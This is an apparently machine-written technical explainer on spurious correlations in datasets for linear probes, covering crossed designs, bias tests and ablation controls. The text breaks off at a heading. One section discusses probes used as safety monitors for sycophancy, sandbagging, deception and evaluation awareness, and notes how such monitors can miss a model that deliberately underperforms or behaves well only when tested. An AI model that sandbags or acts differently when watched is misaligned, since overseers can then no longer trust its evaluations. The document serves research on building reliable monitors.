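# Controlling for spurious correlations in datasets for linear probes

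## Linear probes and the correlations that mislead them

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal activations of a neural network, usually to find out whether the network holds some piece of information. The network stays fixed while the probe learns. A probe on a language model might correctly tell whether the character in a sentence is in danger even if the model doesn't represent danger. If some word appears mostly in the sentences where the character is in danger, the probe may have learned to detect that word, and its success then shows only that the model's activations encode the word. Whether a probe's success shows that the model represents the state in question therefore depends largely on the dataset.

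*Probing Classifiers*, a critical review by Belinkov (2021), traces the method to two groups who in 2015 trained classifiers on word embeddings (fixed vectors, one for each word) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the term "linear classifier probe" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), and found that classes were easier to separate with a linear classifier in deeper layers of the network. Probes have since become practical tools. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes probes that flag high-stakes conversations with Llama-3.3-70B, a large language model. These probes add little computation because they use activations the model already computes while it answers.

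### Activations, labels and scores

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector for each token, called an activation, which is often several thousand numbers long. An experimenter has to choose which activations to use. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), which uses probes to predict whether a model will solve a problem, based on activations from before it starts to answer, searches over layers and token positions. Other papers average the activations over all the tokens of the text. Either way, each text ends up as one vector, h.

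Each text also carries a label, the answer that the probe should give, say 1 for "in danger" and 0 for "safe". The probe multiplies every number in h by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

score = w · h + b

The logistic function then turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A positive score gives a probability above one half, and the probe classifies the text as "in danger". Training chooses w and b to minimize the average loss, where the loss on one text is −log p if the label is 1 and −log(1 − p) if the label is 0. The vector w is a direction in activation space, and the probe uses only each text's position along it. Training uses only the activations and labels, so any direction that correlates with the labels will lower the loss, whether or not it represents danger.

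With thousands of weights and a few hundred texts, a probe can fit its training texts perfectly without learning anything general. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 visual concepts on an image network, using 50 positive and 50 negative pictures for each, and all 148 probes separated their training pictures perfectly. Experimenters therefore report accuracy on a held-out test set of texts not used in training. When two labels are equally common, a classifier with no information scores 50%, the chance level.

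Experimenters can also train the same kind of probe on a randomised network, a copy of the model with untrained or shuffled weights, and compare the results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports this comparison for parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) in BERT, an early language model. Probes on the trained model did reliably better than probes on randomised copies only at the middle layers, because much of the information is already in the word vectors that enter the network, and random layers preserve it. Probes can therefore easily find word-level information in activations, whether or not the model has done anything with it.

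### The fish and the hamster

The following example is constructed, and nobody has run it on a model. Each sentence puts an animal in a place, as in "The fish is on the dry path" or "The hamster is in the pond". The animal is the entity, the place is the context, and the state is whether the animal is in danger. The state depends on both the entity and the context, since a fish is in danger on the path and safe in the pond, while a hamster is safe on the path and in danger in the pond.

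Suppose that an experimenter collects 200 such sentences, with varied wording, in these proportions:

| Entity and context | State | Sentences | Answer from the rule "fish means danger" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish on the dry path | In danger | 80 | In danger |
| Fish in the pond | Safe | 20 | In danger (wrong) |
| Hamster on the dry path | Safe | 80 | Safe |
| Hamster in the pond | In danger | 20 | Safe (wrong) |

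The usual checks don't reveal that the animal is correlated with danger. The dataset has 100 dangerous sentences and 100 safe ones, and as many fish as hamsters. Half the sentences for each place are dangerous (80 of 160 for the path and 20 of 40 for the pond), so a classifier that knows only the place scores 50%. But 80 of the 100 fish are in danger, compared with 20 of the 100 hamsters. The rule in the last column therefore gets 160 of 200 sentences right, or 80%, without using the place.

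A probe will learn this rule if nothing in h predicts danger better. Suppose one number in h is +1 for a fish and −1 for a hamster, and the rest carry no information. The loss is then smallest when the weight on that number is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, and b is zero. The probe gives every fish sentence a 0.8 probability of danger and every hamster sentence 0.2, matching the proportions in the data. The average loss falls to 0.50, from 0.69 for a probe that always outputs 0.5.

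The held-out test does not catch it. If the experimenter draws the test sentences at random from the same collection, four in five of the fish in the test set will be in danger too, give or take some luck, and the accuracy will again come out near 80%. Set against a chance level of 50%, that looks like a probe that has found danger, when all it has found is the animal's name. The pond sentences would show the mistake, as the probe gets all 40 of them wrong, but they make up only a fifth of the data and the average hides them. (With 50 sentences in each row of the table, the same rule would score 50%.)

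This is a spurious correlation, a link in the dataset between the label and something other than the target state, which lets a probe predict the label without using that state. The correlation need not exist outside the dataset. Here, it arose because the experimenter collected too many sentences in which fish are on dry paths.

### High accuracy does not settle it

Even a highly accurate probe can rely partly on a spurious correlation. Reading the name alone gets a probe to only 80%, so a probe that scored 98% would have to use something else, but it could still be using the name too. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a short argument that carries over to the animals. Suppose one probe's score is 1 for danger and 0 for safety, and a second probe's score is the same, plus 0.5 whenever the animal is a fish. The second probe gives a fish on the path 1.5, a hamster in the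 pond 1, a fish in the pond 0.5 and a hamster on the path 0. Every dangerous sentence still scores above every safe one, so with a cut-off at 0.75 both probes are right every time. But the second score also depends on whether the animal is a fish, and accuracy on these sentences cannot reveal this.

Klein then measured how large such mixtures get in practice. One test used restaurant reviews, with the customer's opinion of the service as the target and their opinion of the food as the nuisance, a distinct attribute that may correlate with the target. In the training data, the two opinions agreed 90% of the time. Klein compared probes that were statistically equivalent to the best one at ranking good service above bad, and measured how their scores changed when a review was edited to change only the opinion of the food. On Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized language model, these edits moved the "service"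 score by between 54% and 83% of the distance between the two service classes.

The systematic shift came mainly from the training data. When Klein trained probes on data in which target and nuisance were uncorrelated, the shift nearly vanished in three of the four settings and shrank in the fourth, the restaurant reviews. Probes can also learn a correlation that exists only because of how the data were sampled. In ordinary Amazon reviews, first-person writing is almost unrelated to whether the review is negative. When Klein resampled the reviews so that the two were correlated, the probes learned to treat first-person wording as a sign of sentiment. They relied on it more strongly than on negation, which does correlate with negative reviews in ordinary data. Part of this evidence rests on edits that language models wrote and checked, which can change more than intended, though people wrote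 the edits to the restaurant reviews.

The experiment by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues goes further and leaves the target out of a probe's training data altogether. They trained an ordinary probe for a concept, such as "horse", and collected pictures without a horse that the probe wrongly flagged. They then trained a second probe to tell those pictures from ordinary pictures without a horse, and tested both probes on real horses. Averaged over the 148 concepts, the ordinary probes scored 81% and the probes trained without the target scored 74%, against a chance level of 50%. Since a probe can score 74% without a single example of the target, 81% is not strong evidence that the ordinary probes detect the concept itself. The result doesn't show that scenery explains nearly all of the 81%, however, because the first probe picked the training pictures for the second, which therefore inherits some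 of its direction, and because a cow mistaken for a horse may share real features with one.

Even a probe unaffected by spurious correlations would show only that the state is decodable, meaning that it can be read from the activations, which is a weaker claim than that the model represents or uses it.

### When the probe is a safety monitor

These errors are more serious when people rely on a probe to watch a model for bad behaviour. For example, a team might train a probe for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, on real examples from its own model. If the model in those examples flatters only users who seem to be looking for validation, the probe may learn to recognise users who want validation instead of sycophancy. It would then miss the rarer cases, which nobody has noticed yet, where the model flatters other users.

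Suppose a team wants a probe to detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a task than it could. The team has no natural examples, so it produces some with an elaborate procedure and uses the model's ordinary output as the honest examples. The probe may learn to detect traces of the procedure instead of sandbagging. It would then score very well on the team's held-out set, where the sandbagging examples contain the same traces, but it could miss cases where the model sandbags on its own.

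Both cases are hypothetical, but people who build such datasets already guard against the second. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes 163,016 transcripts for training probes to detect knowing falsehoods. Some of the transcripts come from deception games in which a model produced its own lines ("on-policy" text). The builders added off-policy text, which the model did not produce, to the same groups of transcripts so that a probe could not use a text's origin as a shortcut.

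Published probes have had this problem. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier linear probes for truth, lying and deception, and finds that they differ most in what their training data contains. Some of the probes presented as deception probes had in effect been trained on examples of lying, which can occur without deception, as when an actor speaks a false line. *Position* (2026), a paper on the standard of evidence in research on misaligned models, tests one published set of deception probes on texts that involve no intention to deceive, including sarcasm, a "wrong answers only" game, a medieval peasant who knows only what a peasant would, and a model translating somebody else's lie. The probes often flagged these texts as deceptive.

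The clearest figures come from work on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. This matters because a model that can tell might behave well only when tested. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B in what had been the standard way, to separate benchmark questions from users' chat messages. The probe classed 98.8% of the benchmark questions as evaluation, but it had learned to recognize their format. When Devbunova had another model rewrite ordinary user requests in the layout of a benchmark, for instance as multiple-choice questions, the probe classed 94.5% of those as evaluation too. It classed 0% of conversational prompts from a test dataset as evaluation.

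When Devbunova trained on all four combinations of purpose and layout, the error on the rewritten requests fell to 7.2%. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't quite show that the new probe detects evaluation. All the real-use prompts, rewritten or not, came from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with chatbots, and all the test prompts came from other datasets. A probe that had learned to recognise what ShareGPT users ask about could have scored just as well.

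## Building a dataset in which neither part predicts the state

In the example of the fish and the hamster, a probe could reach 80% just by reading the animal's name. A crossed dataset removes that possibility. It combines entities with contexts so that each entity and each context occurs equally often with every label. With E for the entity, C for the context and Y for the state, the dataset has to satisfy two equations:

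P(Y | E) = P(Y)

P(Y | C) = P(Y)

P(Y | E) is the probability of each state among the sentences about one entity. The equations mean that fish and hamsters are in danger equally often, and that animals are in danger equally often on the path and in the pond. The entity and the context together must still determine the state, so that anyone who knows the animal and the place can work out whether the animal is in danger. Without that requirement, a dataset with random labels would satisfy the equations, but its labels would have no pattern for a probe to learn.

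Information theory expresses the same conditions in bits. When two states are equally likely, the uncertainty about the state is 1 bit. The mutual information I(Y; E) is how much knowing the entity reduces that uncertainty. It ranges from 0, when the entity gives no information about the state, to 1, when the entity determines the state. The table compares the earlier dataset with one that has 50 sentences for each combination of animal and place.

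| Quantity | Earlier dataset (80, 20, 80 and 20 sentences) | Crossed dataset (50 sentences per combination) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all sentences with danger | 50% | 50% |
| Share of fish in danger | 80% | 50% |
| Share of animals on the path in danger | 50% | 50% |
| I(Y; E) | 0.28 bits | 0 bits |
| I(Y; C) | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| I(Y; E, C) | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Both datasets have equal numbers of dangerous and safe sentences, so balancing the labels is not enough to prevent spurious correlations. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also balanced the labels in all their image datasets, yet the probes they trained with the target concept and those they trained without it had similar directions. The average cosine similarity between them was 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The similarity was only 0.44 between probes for "sink" and "toilet", two different objects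 found in similar rooms.

Crossing also makes the task harder for a linear probe, which is useful because the probe can then classify all four combinations correctly only if the model has already combined the animal with the place. If the activation vector were just the sum of a vector for the animal and a vector for the place, the probe's score would be a number for the animal plus a number for the place. The two dangerous combinations contain one fish, one hamster, one path and one pond between them, and so do the two safe ones, so both pairs would have the same total score. The probe therefore could not score both dangerous combinations above zero and both safe ones below it. At best it would get three of the four right, and ordinary logistic training would assign all four a probability of 0.5.

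### Why collecting more data does not help

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) extend the requirement from two parts of the text to every simple feature. They argue that in a task meant to measure language understanding, no single word should carry information about the label. The word "amazing" usually appears in positive film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also be sarcastic or negated. A classifier that relies on the word's correlation with praise has learned how people tend to write reviews.

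They also give a simple model of how such correlations get into a dataset. A person draws examples from an unbiased pool. Whenever an example has a certain feature and the label 0, the person rejects it with probability r and draws again. Among the examples with that feature that remain, the share with label 1 is

1 / (2 − r)

In the earlier dataset, 80% of the fish were in danger, which corresponds to r = 0.75, as if the experimenter had skipped three in four of the safe fish. Collecting ten times as many sentences in the same way would only bring the share closer to 80%. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the model approximates the result, not that people literally collect data this way.

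The same paper gives a test for finding these words. If a word occurs n times, a share p̂ of them with a certain label, and the share without any bias would be p₀, then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

For the fish, z is 0.3 / 0.05 = 6, far more than chance would produce. z depends on the number of occurrences as well as the share. A word that appears with danger in 55% of its occurrences has a z of 1 if it occurs 100 times and a z of 10 if it occurs 10,000 times. When Gardner and colleagues ran the test on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled as entailment, contradiction or neither, it flagged ordinary words such as "for", "to" and "near" as well as obvious predictors like "nobody". They then gave single words to a model trained on SNLI. Words with a high z raised the model's probability for their class by 8 to 15 percentage points on average, compared with words with a low z. One-word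 inputs are unnatural, so the effect in full sentences may differ. An experimenter can run the z-test on every word of a probing dataset before computing any activations.

### Filling in the table of combinations

The construction starts with a list of entities and a list of contexts. The experimenter then writes the state into every cell of the table they form:

| | In the pond | In the lake | On the path | On the lawn |
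|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carp | Safe | Safe | In danger | In danger |
| Goldfish | Safe | Safe | In danger | In danger |
| Hamster | In danger | In danger | Safe | Safe |
| Gerbil | In danger | In danger | Safe | Safe |

Every row and every column has two dangerous cells and two safe ones. With 25 sentences in each cell, the dataset has 400 sentences, and each animal and each place appears in 50 dangerous and 50 safe ones. Adding a duck would upset this balance, because a duck is safe in all four places and the word "duck" would predict the label. Adding a frying pan would too, because it is dangerous for every animal. The experimenter has to leave both out, or add places where the duck is in danger and, if any exist, animals that are safe in a frying pan.

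Often the sentences already exist and the cells are unequal, like the cells of 80 and 20 in the earlier dataset. The experimenter can subsample, keeping 20 random sentences from each cell, which leaves 80 of the 200. The experimenter can instead reweight, counting each sentence from the small cells four times in the loss and in the accuracy. Reweighting keeps all the sentences, but the results then depend heavily on the 40 in the small cells. The effective sample size, usually calculated as the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, is 320² / 800 = 128 sentences.

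Neither method can fill an empty cell. In a two-by-two table, one empty cell makes it impossible to balance the dataset. Without sentences about fish in the pond, for example, every fish in the dataset is in danger, so the name predicts the label again. A larger table can still be balanced with an empty cell. If there are no sentences about a carp in a pond, the experimenter can keep every row and column balanced by using half as many sentences about carp as about goldfish, and half as many about the pond as about the lake. If many cells are empty, it is better to write the missing sentences or drop the entity.

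### Length, wording and the probed token

In a crossed dataset, any feature that depends on the animal alone or on the place alone is balanced automatically. The word "on" goes with the path and "in" with the pond, but neither predicts danger. Features that depend on both parts can still leak the label, and sentence length is an easy one to miss. Suppose "fish" is one token and "hamster" is two. The sentences then have these lengths, without the full stop:

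| Sentence | Tokens | State |
|---|---|---|
| The fish is on the dry path | 7 | In danger |
| The fish is in the pond | 6 | Safe |
| The hamster is on the dry path | 8 | Safe |
| The hamster is in the pond | 7 | In danger |

Every dangerous sentence has seven tokens and no safe sentence does. The average length is the same for both states, so comparing averages would not reveal the problem. A probe could use sentence length to tell the states apart if the activations encode whether a sentence has seven tokens. Giving all the animals the same number of tokens, and likewise all the places, would fix this, for instance by deleting "dry" and replacing the hamster with an animal whose name is one token.

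If the dataset uses several templates for the wording around the two parts, each template should appear equally often in every cell, with the animal and the place in the same order. Otherwise, a template that is more common in two of the cells could predict the state.

Word order also limits which token the experimenter can probe, because most large language models compute the activation at a token only from that token and the ones before it. In "The fish is on the path", the activation at "fish" cannot contain information about the path, so a probe there could not detect danger even if the model represents it. The probed token should come after both the animal and the place, and it should be the same token at the same position in every sentence, such as a full stop at the end. If the experimenter probes the last word instead, the activation directly contains the name of the place, and differences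 between the words add noise.

### Three ways to get the combinations

One way is to invent a small world and assign the states at random. A text might place a key, a ball and a coin in three numbered boxes, and the probe has to predict which box holds the ball. The object's name cannot predict the box, since nothing in the model's training links balls with box 3. Studies of entity tracking, a model's ability to follow where things are through a text, use worlds of this kind. But random assignment balances the data only on average. If each object appears in 100 texts with two possible states, about 6% of the objects will end up with a split of 60 to 40 or worse, so it is safer to fix how many times each object gets each state and shuffle the order. The context can also narrow down the answer. If there are seven boxes and the text mentions three, a reader who doesn't know which object to look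 for can still rule out the other four. Filling every box avoids this.

Natural combinations such as the fish and the hamster are a more demanding test, because the sentence never mentions danger and the model has to supply the knowledge that fish need water. However, few suitable cases occur naturally. Natural combinations also bring their own correlations. The dangerous ones here are also the unusual ones, so a probe could detect unusualness instead of danger, and crossing the parts cannot remove that shortcut.

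The third source is pairs of texts that are identical except for the span that decides the label, such as "The fish is on the path" and "The fish is in the pond". Every shared word occurs once with each label, so the animal is balanced without any counting. Pairing does not balance the span that changes. For a fish, the path is dangerous and the pond is safe, and more pairs about fish would not remove that correlation. Adding the same pair about a hamster reverses the labels and completes the crossed design.

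### A recipe for pairs, and what leaked through it

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built six datasets of this kind, each with over a million texts. They had found that the words alone predicted the labels in many public safety datasets. On the 14 datasets they could score, a classifier given only words and pairs of adjacent words reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00. AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen positive text higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

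Their recipe starts with public data. If the dataset uses a surrounding text, they put both members of a pair in the same one. Only the span that decides the label changes. The label comes from the construction, from human annotators or from which side of the pair the text is on. They keep related texts, such as all statements about birthplaces, together when they split the data into training and test sets. Their simpler probe reads a chat-format token after the statement, so the token itself is the same in every text. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) similarly used paired contexts for a toxicity probe, to separate toxicity from surface keywords.

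The dataset for truth shows how to treat the part that changes. One pair consists of "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army", which is true, and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps", which is false. The false answer is always the true answer for somebody else, so the same answers appear in both true and false statements. This comes close to crossing, but an answer may not appear equally often in each. Wu and Wei also removed facts in which the subject and the answer share a word, and dropped one type of fact because they could find false answers for only 758 of its 1,657 subjects.

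Some cues remained in the test set. A classifier that reads one statement at a time reached an AUROC of 0.85 on statements about given names and 0.61 on statements that one thing is a subclass of another. Wu and Wei attribute this to spelling and left the test set as it was. In one of their examples, the true given name of Genichi Kawakami is "Gen'ichi" and the false one is "Angelo", so a classifier may only need to compare the letters of the given name with those of the full name.

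Their dataset of harmful requests was harder to balance, because no table of facts supplies the changed words. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote each harmful request with a harmless version. For example, "Tell me which printer turns out passable twenty pound notes at home" became a question about stage money. A program kept a running count, for each side, of the pairs in which a word appeared only on that side. Once a word's count was 30 higher for one side than for the other, the program listed it for use on the side with the lower count. Even so, the count for "own" ended up 14,815 higher on the harmless side, and the count for "never" ended up 13,896 higher on the harmful side. Editing reduced these differences to 5,988 and 7,377, out of 522,671 pairs.

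The remaining imbalance in "own" is not due to chance. Even if the word appeared in every text, an excess of 5,988 would give it a z of about 5.9 on the test by Gardner and colleagues. But the imbalance is small, and a probe could gain very little accuracy from that word alone. The filters may also have added a cue. They rejected pairs with words such as "fake" or "illegal" in the harmful request but allowed them in the harmless twin, so any such word that remains in the dataset indicates a harmless request. Banning the words from both requests would have avoided this.

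When a dataset keeps both members of every pair, the shared words are balanced exactly even if every edit flips the label, and only the changed words need checking. Gardner and colleagues recommend edits that change the label only about half the time, which seems to conflict with pairing, but their results concern the edited texts on their own. In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about paragraphs, the label changed in 43% of cases for the median word, and almost no word in the edited questions predicted the answer. In a set of film reviews where every edit flipped the label, as many words predicted the label in the edited texts as in the originals.

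### What repeated words did to edge probing

Biased items can distort a probe's results. In edge probing, a probe receives the vector for a word or phrase, or for two of them, and predicts a grammatical or semantic label, such as whether a name refers to a person. Earlier studies had often found that probes did about as well on a randomised network as on a trained one, which raised doubts about whether the probes measured anything the model had learned. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) examined 17 older datasets covering 10 tasks and found that many test items also occurred in the training data, always with the same label, so a probe could get them right by memorising words. In CoNLL-2003, a dataset of named entities, 87% of the test items were repeated in this way.

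Ray Choudhury and Kalra removed these items from the test data and compared BERT and RoBERTa, a similar pretrained model, with randomly initialised copies. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes on BERT for four of the datasets. The figures before removal are calculated from the relative drops they report.

| Dataset and task | Pretrained, before | Random, before | Pretrained, after | Random, after |
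|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003, named entities | 97% | 83% | 88% | 54% |
| Penn Treebank, parts of speech | 97% | 66% | 83% | 25% |
| Penn Treebank, whether two words are grammatically linked | 69% | 66% | 64% | 63% |
| DPR, what a pronoun refers to | 51% | 50% | 48% | 50% |

For named entities, the gap between the pretrained and the random network grew from 14 to 34 percentage points. In 11 of the 17 datasets, the random network lost more accuracy than the pretrained one. Most of the other datasets either contained few memorisable items or, like the test of grammatical links, showed little difference between the networks with a linear probe either way.

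Part of the wider gap follows from the filter, which removes exactly the items that a memorising probe answers correctly. A probe on a random network can do little except memorise. The probes also trained on the biased data in both cases, so the filter made the test set harder but did not balance it. The study still shows that the high scores of the random networks came largely from repeated words. In the terms used above, the word alone nearly determined the label, so P(Y | E) was far from P(Y).

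### Can balancing go too far?

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, reply to Gardner and colleagues that balancing cannot remove every spurious correlation. They give a training set of four phrases: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the sentiment. But a model can memorise the four phrases without learning what "not" means, and it will then fail on "not very good". Balancing pairs of words as well would prevent this, but "very good" would then have to be negative as often as positive, which would leave nothing to learn. In general, a dataset balanced for every combination of words up to the length of its longest text contains no signal.

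Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that removing correlations can take useful knowledge away from a model. People rarely state everything, so readers need default assumptions, such as that someone who receives a gift is probably happy, or that a question about the president probably concerns the current one. A model trained on data in which gift recipients are unhappy half the time would lose the first default. They would prefer training data with richer contexts, such as negation and sarcasm, and models that can decline to answer when a text is ambiguous. They accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and helps models generalise.

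Losing useful defaults matters little in a dataset used only to diagnose a model. Only the probe learns from the balanced data, so the model keeps everything it has learned about gifts and fish, and the experimenter wants the probe to have no defaults. The two sides disagree less here than their papers' titles suggest. Gardner and colleagues accept that relying on "amazing" is sensible if the goal is just to sort reviews, and Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend building large test sets instead of large training sets.

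The problem of memorised combinations applies in full. One of their examples is the logical function XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The fish and the hamster follow the same pattern, since an animal is in danger when exactly one of "lives in water" and "is in water" is true. Only the combination of animal and place predicts the label, which is unavoidable because the state depends on that combination. Further balancing therefore cannot distinguish a probe that detects danger from one that has memorised which of the four combinations are dangerous. That requires testing the probe on combinations left out of its training data.

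The loss of defaults becomes a problem if the experimenter later uses the probe as a monitor. Half the fish in a crossed dataset are in danger, whereas most real fish are safely in water. A probe trained on that dataset will give probabilities that are too high wherever danger is rare, and it will have no sensible default when a text doesn't mention the place. A team can avoid this by training the monitor on realistic data and keeping the crossed dataset as a test, but the monitor may then learn the spurious correlations in the realistic data.

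## Testing the probe on the entity alone and on the context alone

Even when every cell of a crossed dataset has the right number of sentences, their wording may still correlate with the label. For example, the writer may have called the path "hot" more often when the animal on it was a fish. An experimenter can check for such cues by repeating the whole probing experiment with one part of the text removed. The entity-only control keeps the animal and removes the place, and the context-only control keeps the place and removes the animal. If a probe still predicts the label in either control, the dataset contains a spurious correlation.

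On the earlier dataset, with its 80, 20, 80 and 20 sentences, the entity-only control would score about 80% and the context-only control about 50%. On the crossed dataset, both should score about 50%.

### How to run the controls

The entity-only control has four steps:

1. Remove the context from every training and test text, and keep the original labels.
2. Run the model on the shortened texts and record the new activations.
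3. Train a new probe on these activations, with the same layer, token, regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and search effort as the full-input probe.
4. Test the new probe on the held-out texts.

The context-only control is the same, except that the experimenter removes the entity.

The model has to run again on the entity alone and on the context alone because it mixes the two as it processes a text. The activation at the full stop in "The fish is on the dry path." can contain information about both the fish and the path, and there is no reliable way to remove the information about the path afterwards.

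The control probe also needs a fair chance of finding a cue. If the experimenter chose the best of 32 layers for the full-input probe, the control should get the same search, since a cue may be easier to read at another layer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fits its control probes on the same folds of the data as the real probes and reuses the real probes' penalties. This keeps the probes alike, but a penalty that suits the real probe may be wrong for the control, so it is safer to also tune the control separately. A control with as many parameters as the main probe can still be too weak. In *Before the Choice* (2026), such a control reached an accuracy of 0.403 on one target, while a stronger linear control reached 0.571. Using only the first control would have made the main probe look better than it was.

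All these choices should use only the training data. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) excludes one of its older plots because that plot's best layer was chosen by test accuracy.

The control should use the same split into training and test texts as the full-input probe, and the split should keep matched pairs together. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used pairs of nearly identical texts with opposite labels. A random split often put one text in training and its partner in the test set, and accuracy at one layer was 24%, far below chance, because the probe gave the test text the label it had learned for its partner. With the pairs kept together, accuracy at that layer was 56%. The problem is worse in a control, because removing the words that differ makes the two texts identical. A control score well below 50% is therefore a sign of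 a bad split, not an especially clean dataset.

A programming error can also produce a chance result. The same paper describes a case on Mistral-7B, a language model, where processing a chat-formatted text twice duplicated the marker at its start. The probe's AUROC was 0.534, close to chance, and changed after the duplicate was removed. Somebody will probably investigate such a result in the main experiment, but in a control it looks like a success. The experimenter can guard against this by training another probe on the control's activations to name the animal. If that probe can't tell fish from hamsters, the control could not have found a correlation between fish and danger either.

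### Ways to remove a part

Different ways of removing part of the text can give different results. The table applies four of these ways to the sentence about the fish on the path.

| Method | Entity-only control | Context-only control |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "The fish is." | "On the dry path." |
| Neutral placeholder | "The fish is in some place." | "The thing is on the dry path." |
| Random substitute | The fish in a randomly drawn place | A randomly drawn animal on the dry path |
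| Earlier token | Activation at "fish" in "The fish is on the dry path." | Activation at "path" in "On the dry path is the fish." |

Deletion is the simplest way to isolate the entity or the context, but it is easy to delete too little. For example, "The fish is on" still reveals the place, because "on" is used only with the path. Deletion also leaves fragments that rarely occur in the model's training data. If the model represents them poorly, the probe may miss a cue that it would detect in a whole sentence.

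Replacing the entity with a neutral placeholder keeps the sentence grammatical. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), a study of probes for demographic groups, builds sentences from 340 contexts and pairs such as "man" and "woman". It also puts unmarked words such as "person" into the same contexts, to get sentences that carry no information about the group. The placeholder must be the same in every text. If the experimenter replaces each token of an animal's name with its own blank, a two-token name like "hamster" leaves two blanks and a one-token name like "fish" leaves one, so the number of blanks still gives information about the entity. A placeholder can also hide a cue in the context, because the model may process "the thing" as an object that cannot be in danger and then compute less about the dangers of the place than it would for an animal.

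A random substitute gives the model ordinary sentences, while the label still comes from the original text. The experimenter has to draw the new animal from the full list, including the original one. If the dataset contains only fish and hamsters and the experimenter always swaps one for the other, every new sentence describes the opposite of its label, and a new probe can score 100% by reading the state and reversing it. With the carp, goldfish, hamster and gerbil, excluding the original animal leaves one substitute of the same kind and two of the other, so the label is wrong for two thirds of the new sentences and the same method scores 67%. Drawing from all four lowers the score to 50%. The random animals add noise, though, so this control needs more data to find a weak cue.

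An experimenter can also keep the texts unchanged and shuffle the labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States* does this to measure how much its probes could gain from a state's position in a chain of reasoning. It shuffles the labels among states at the same position, so that each position keeps its success rate and nothing else predicts the label. With the animals, the experimenter would shuffle the labels among the fish and, separately, among the hamsters. In the earlier dataset, 80% of the fish would still be labelled as in danger, but the place would no longer predict which ones. This works only if each entity occurs in many texts, and it tests only for cues in the entity's identity.

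### The built-in control in models that read left to right

Because most large language models read left to right, the activation at position t depends only on the tokens so far, x_1 to x_t:

h_t = f(x_1, …, x_t)

If two sentences start with "The fish is", their activations at "is" are the same, whatever comes next. Reading the activation at "is" in the full sentence therefore gives the same result as deleting everything after that word, so the experimenter can run the entity-only control without changing the text or running the model again.

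In *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained probes on five-word sentences with a subject, a verb and an object. The probes predicted a property of one of these words from the activation at each position. They compared a small Llama model, which reads left to right, with BERT, in which each token's activation can depend on the whole sentence. They also ran the models on each word alone and trained new probes on the resulting activations. The table shows how accurately the probes predicted whether the object was animate, such as a person or an animal.

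| Model and input | Word 1 | Word 2 (subject) | Word 3 (verb) | Word 4 | Word 5 (object) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, full sentence | 53.9% | 50.1% | 50.8% | 50.7% | 100% |
| Llama, word alone | 50.7% | 49.8% | 50.1% | 50.7% | 100% |
| BERT, full sentence | 94.2% | 87.0% | 91.4% | 94.8% | 98.2% |
| BERT, word alone | 51.5% | 53.3% | 50.1% | 48.2% | 100% |

In the full sentence, BERT's activations at the first four words predict the object's animacy well. Without context, probes on the same words perform at chance, so the information must have come from the rest of the sentence. In Llama, probes on the first four words stay near chance even in the full sentence, as expected, because the object comes later. The probes in the table are small neural networks, but linear probes gave a similar pattern for the full sentences.

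When probes were tested on whether a verb has both a causative and an intransitive use, as "break" does, Llama's activation for the first word gave a score of 61% in the full sentence and 51% alone. These scores should match, because a left-to-right model computes the same activation for the first word in both cases. The gap probably comes from a difference in how the two experiments prepared or split the data, a kind of problem that a built-in control can reveal.

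The object's animacy is a property of the object alone, so the probe scored 100% from the target word without any context. Feng and colleagues also tested two properties of verbs in context, duration and telicity (whether the action has a natural end point). For telicity, BERT's probe scored 75% from the verb alone and 83% from the whole sentence. For duration, it scored 83% and 92%. They conclude that context is crucial for these tasks. Context does help, but the verb alone gives most of the accuracy, and a reader who saw only the 92% could easily overestimate how much context adds.

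A probe on an early token is a control only for the part of the sentence that comes first. Testing the other part alone requires sentences in the reverse order, such as "On the dry path is the fish." The control also uses a different token from the main probe, which may use the full stop. The model's activations at the word "is" may not contain much information about the fish, so it is again worth checking that a probe at that token can be used to identify the animal.

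A probe that isn't given a token's activation can still use information about that token if it is given the activation of a later one. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) studies sentences like "Anna promised Maria to leave", where the verb determines who will leave. To check whether its probe relied on particular verbs, the paper retrained the probe on different sets of tokens, from the two nouns without the verb to the verb alone. But the second noun follows the verb, so its activation can contain information about the verb even when the verb's own activation is left out. The paper also held out each verb in turn from the training data, which avoids this problem.

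### Hypothesis-only baselines

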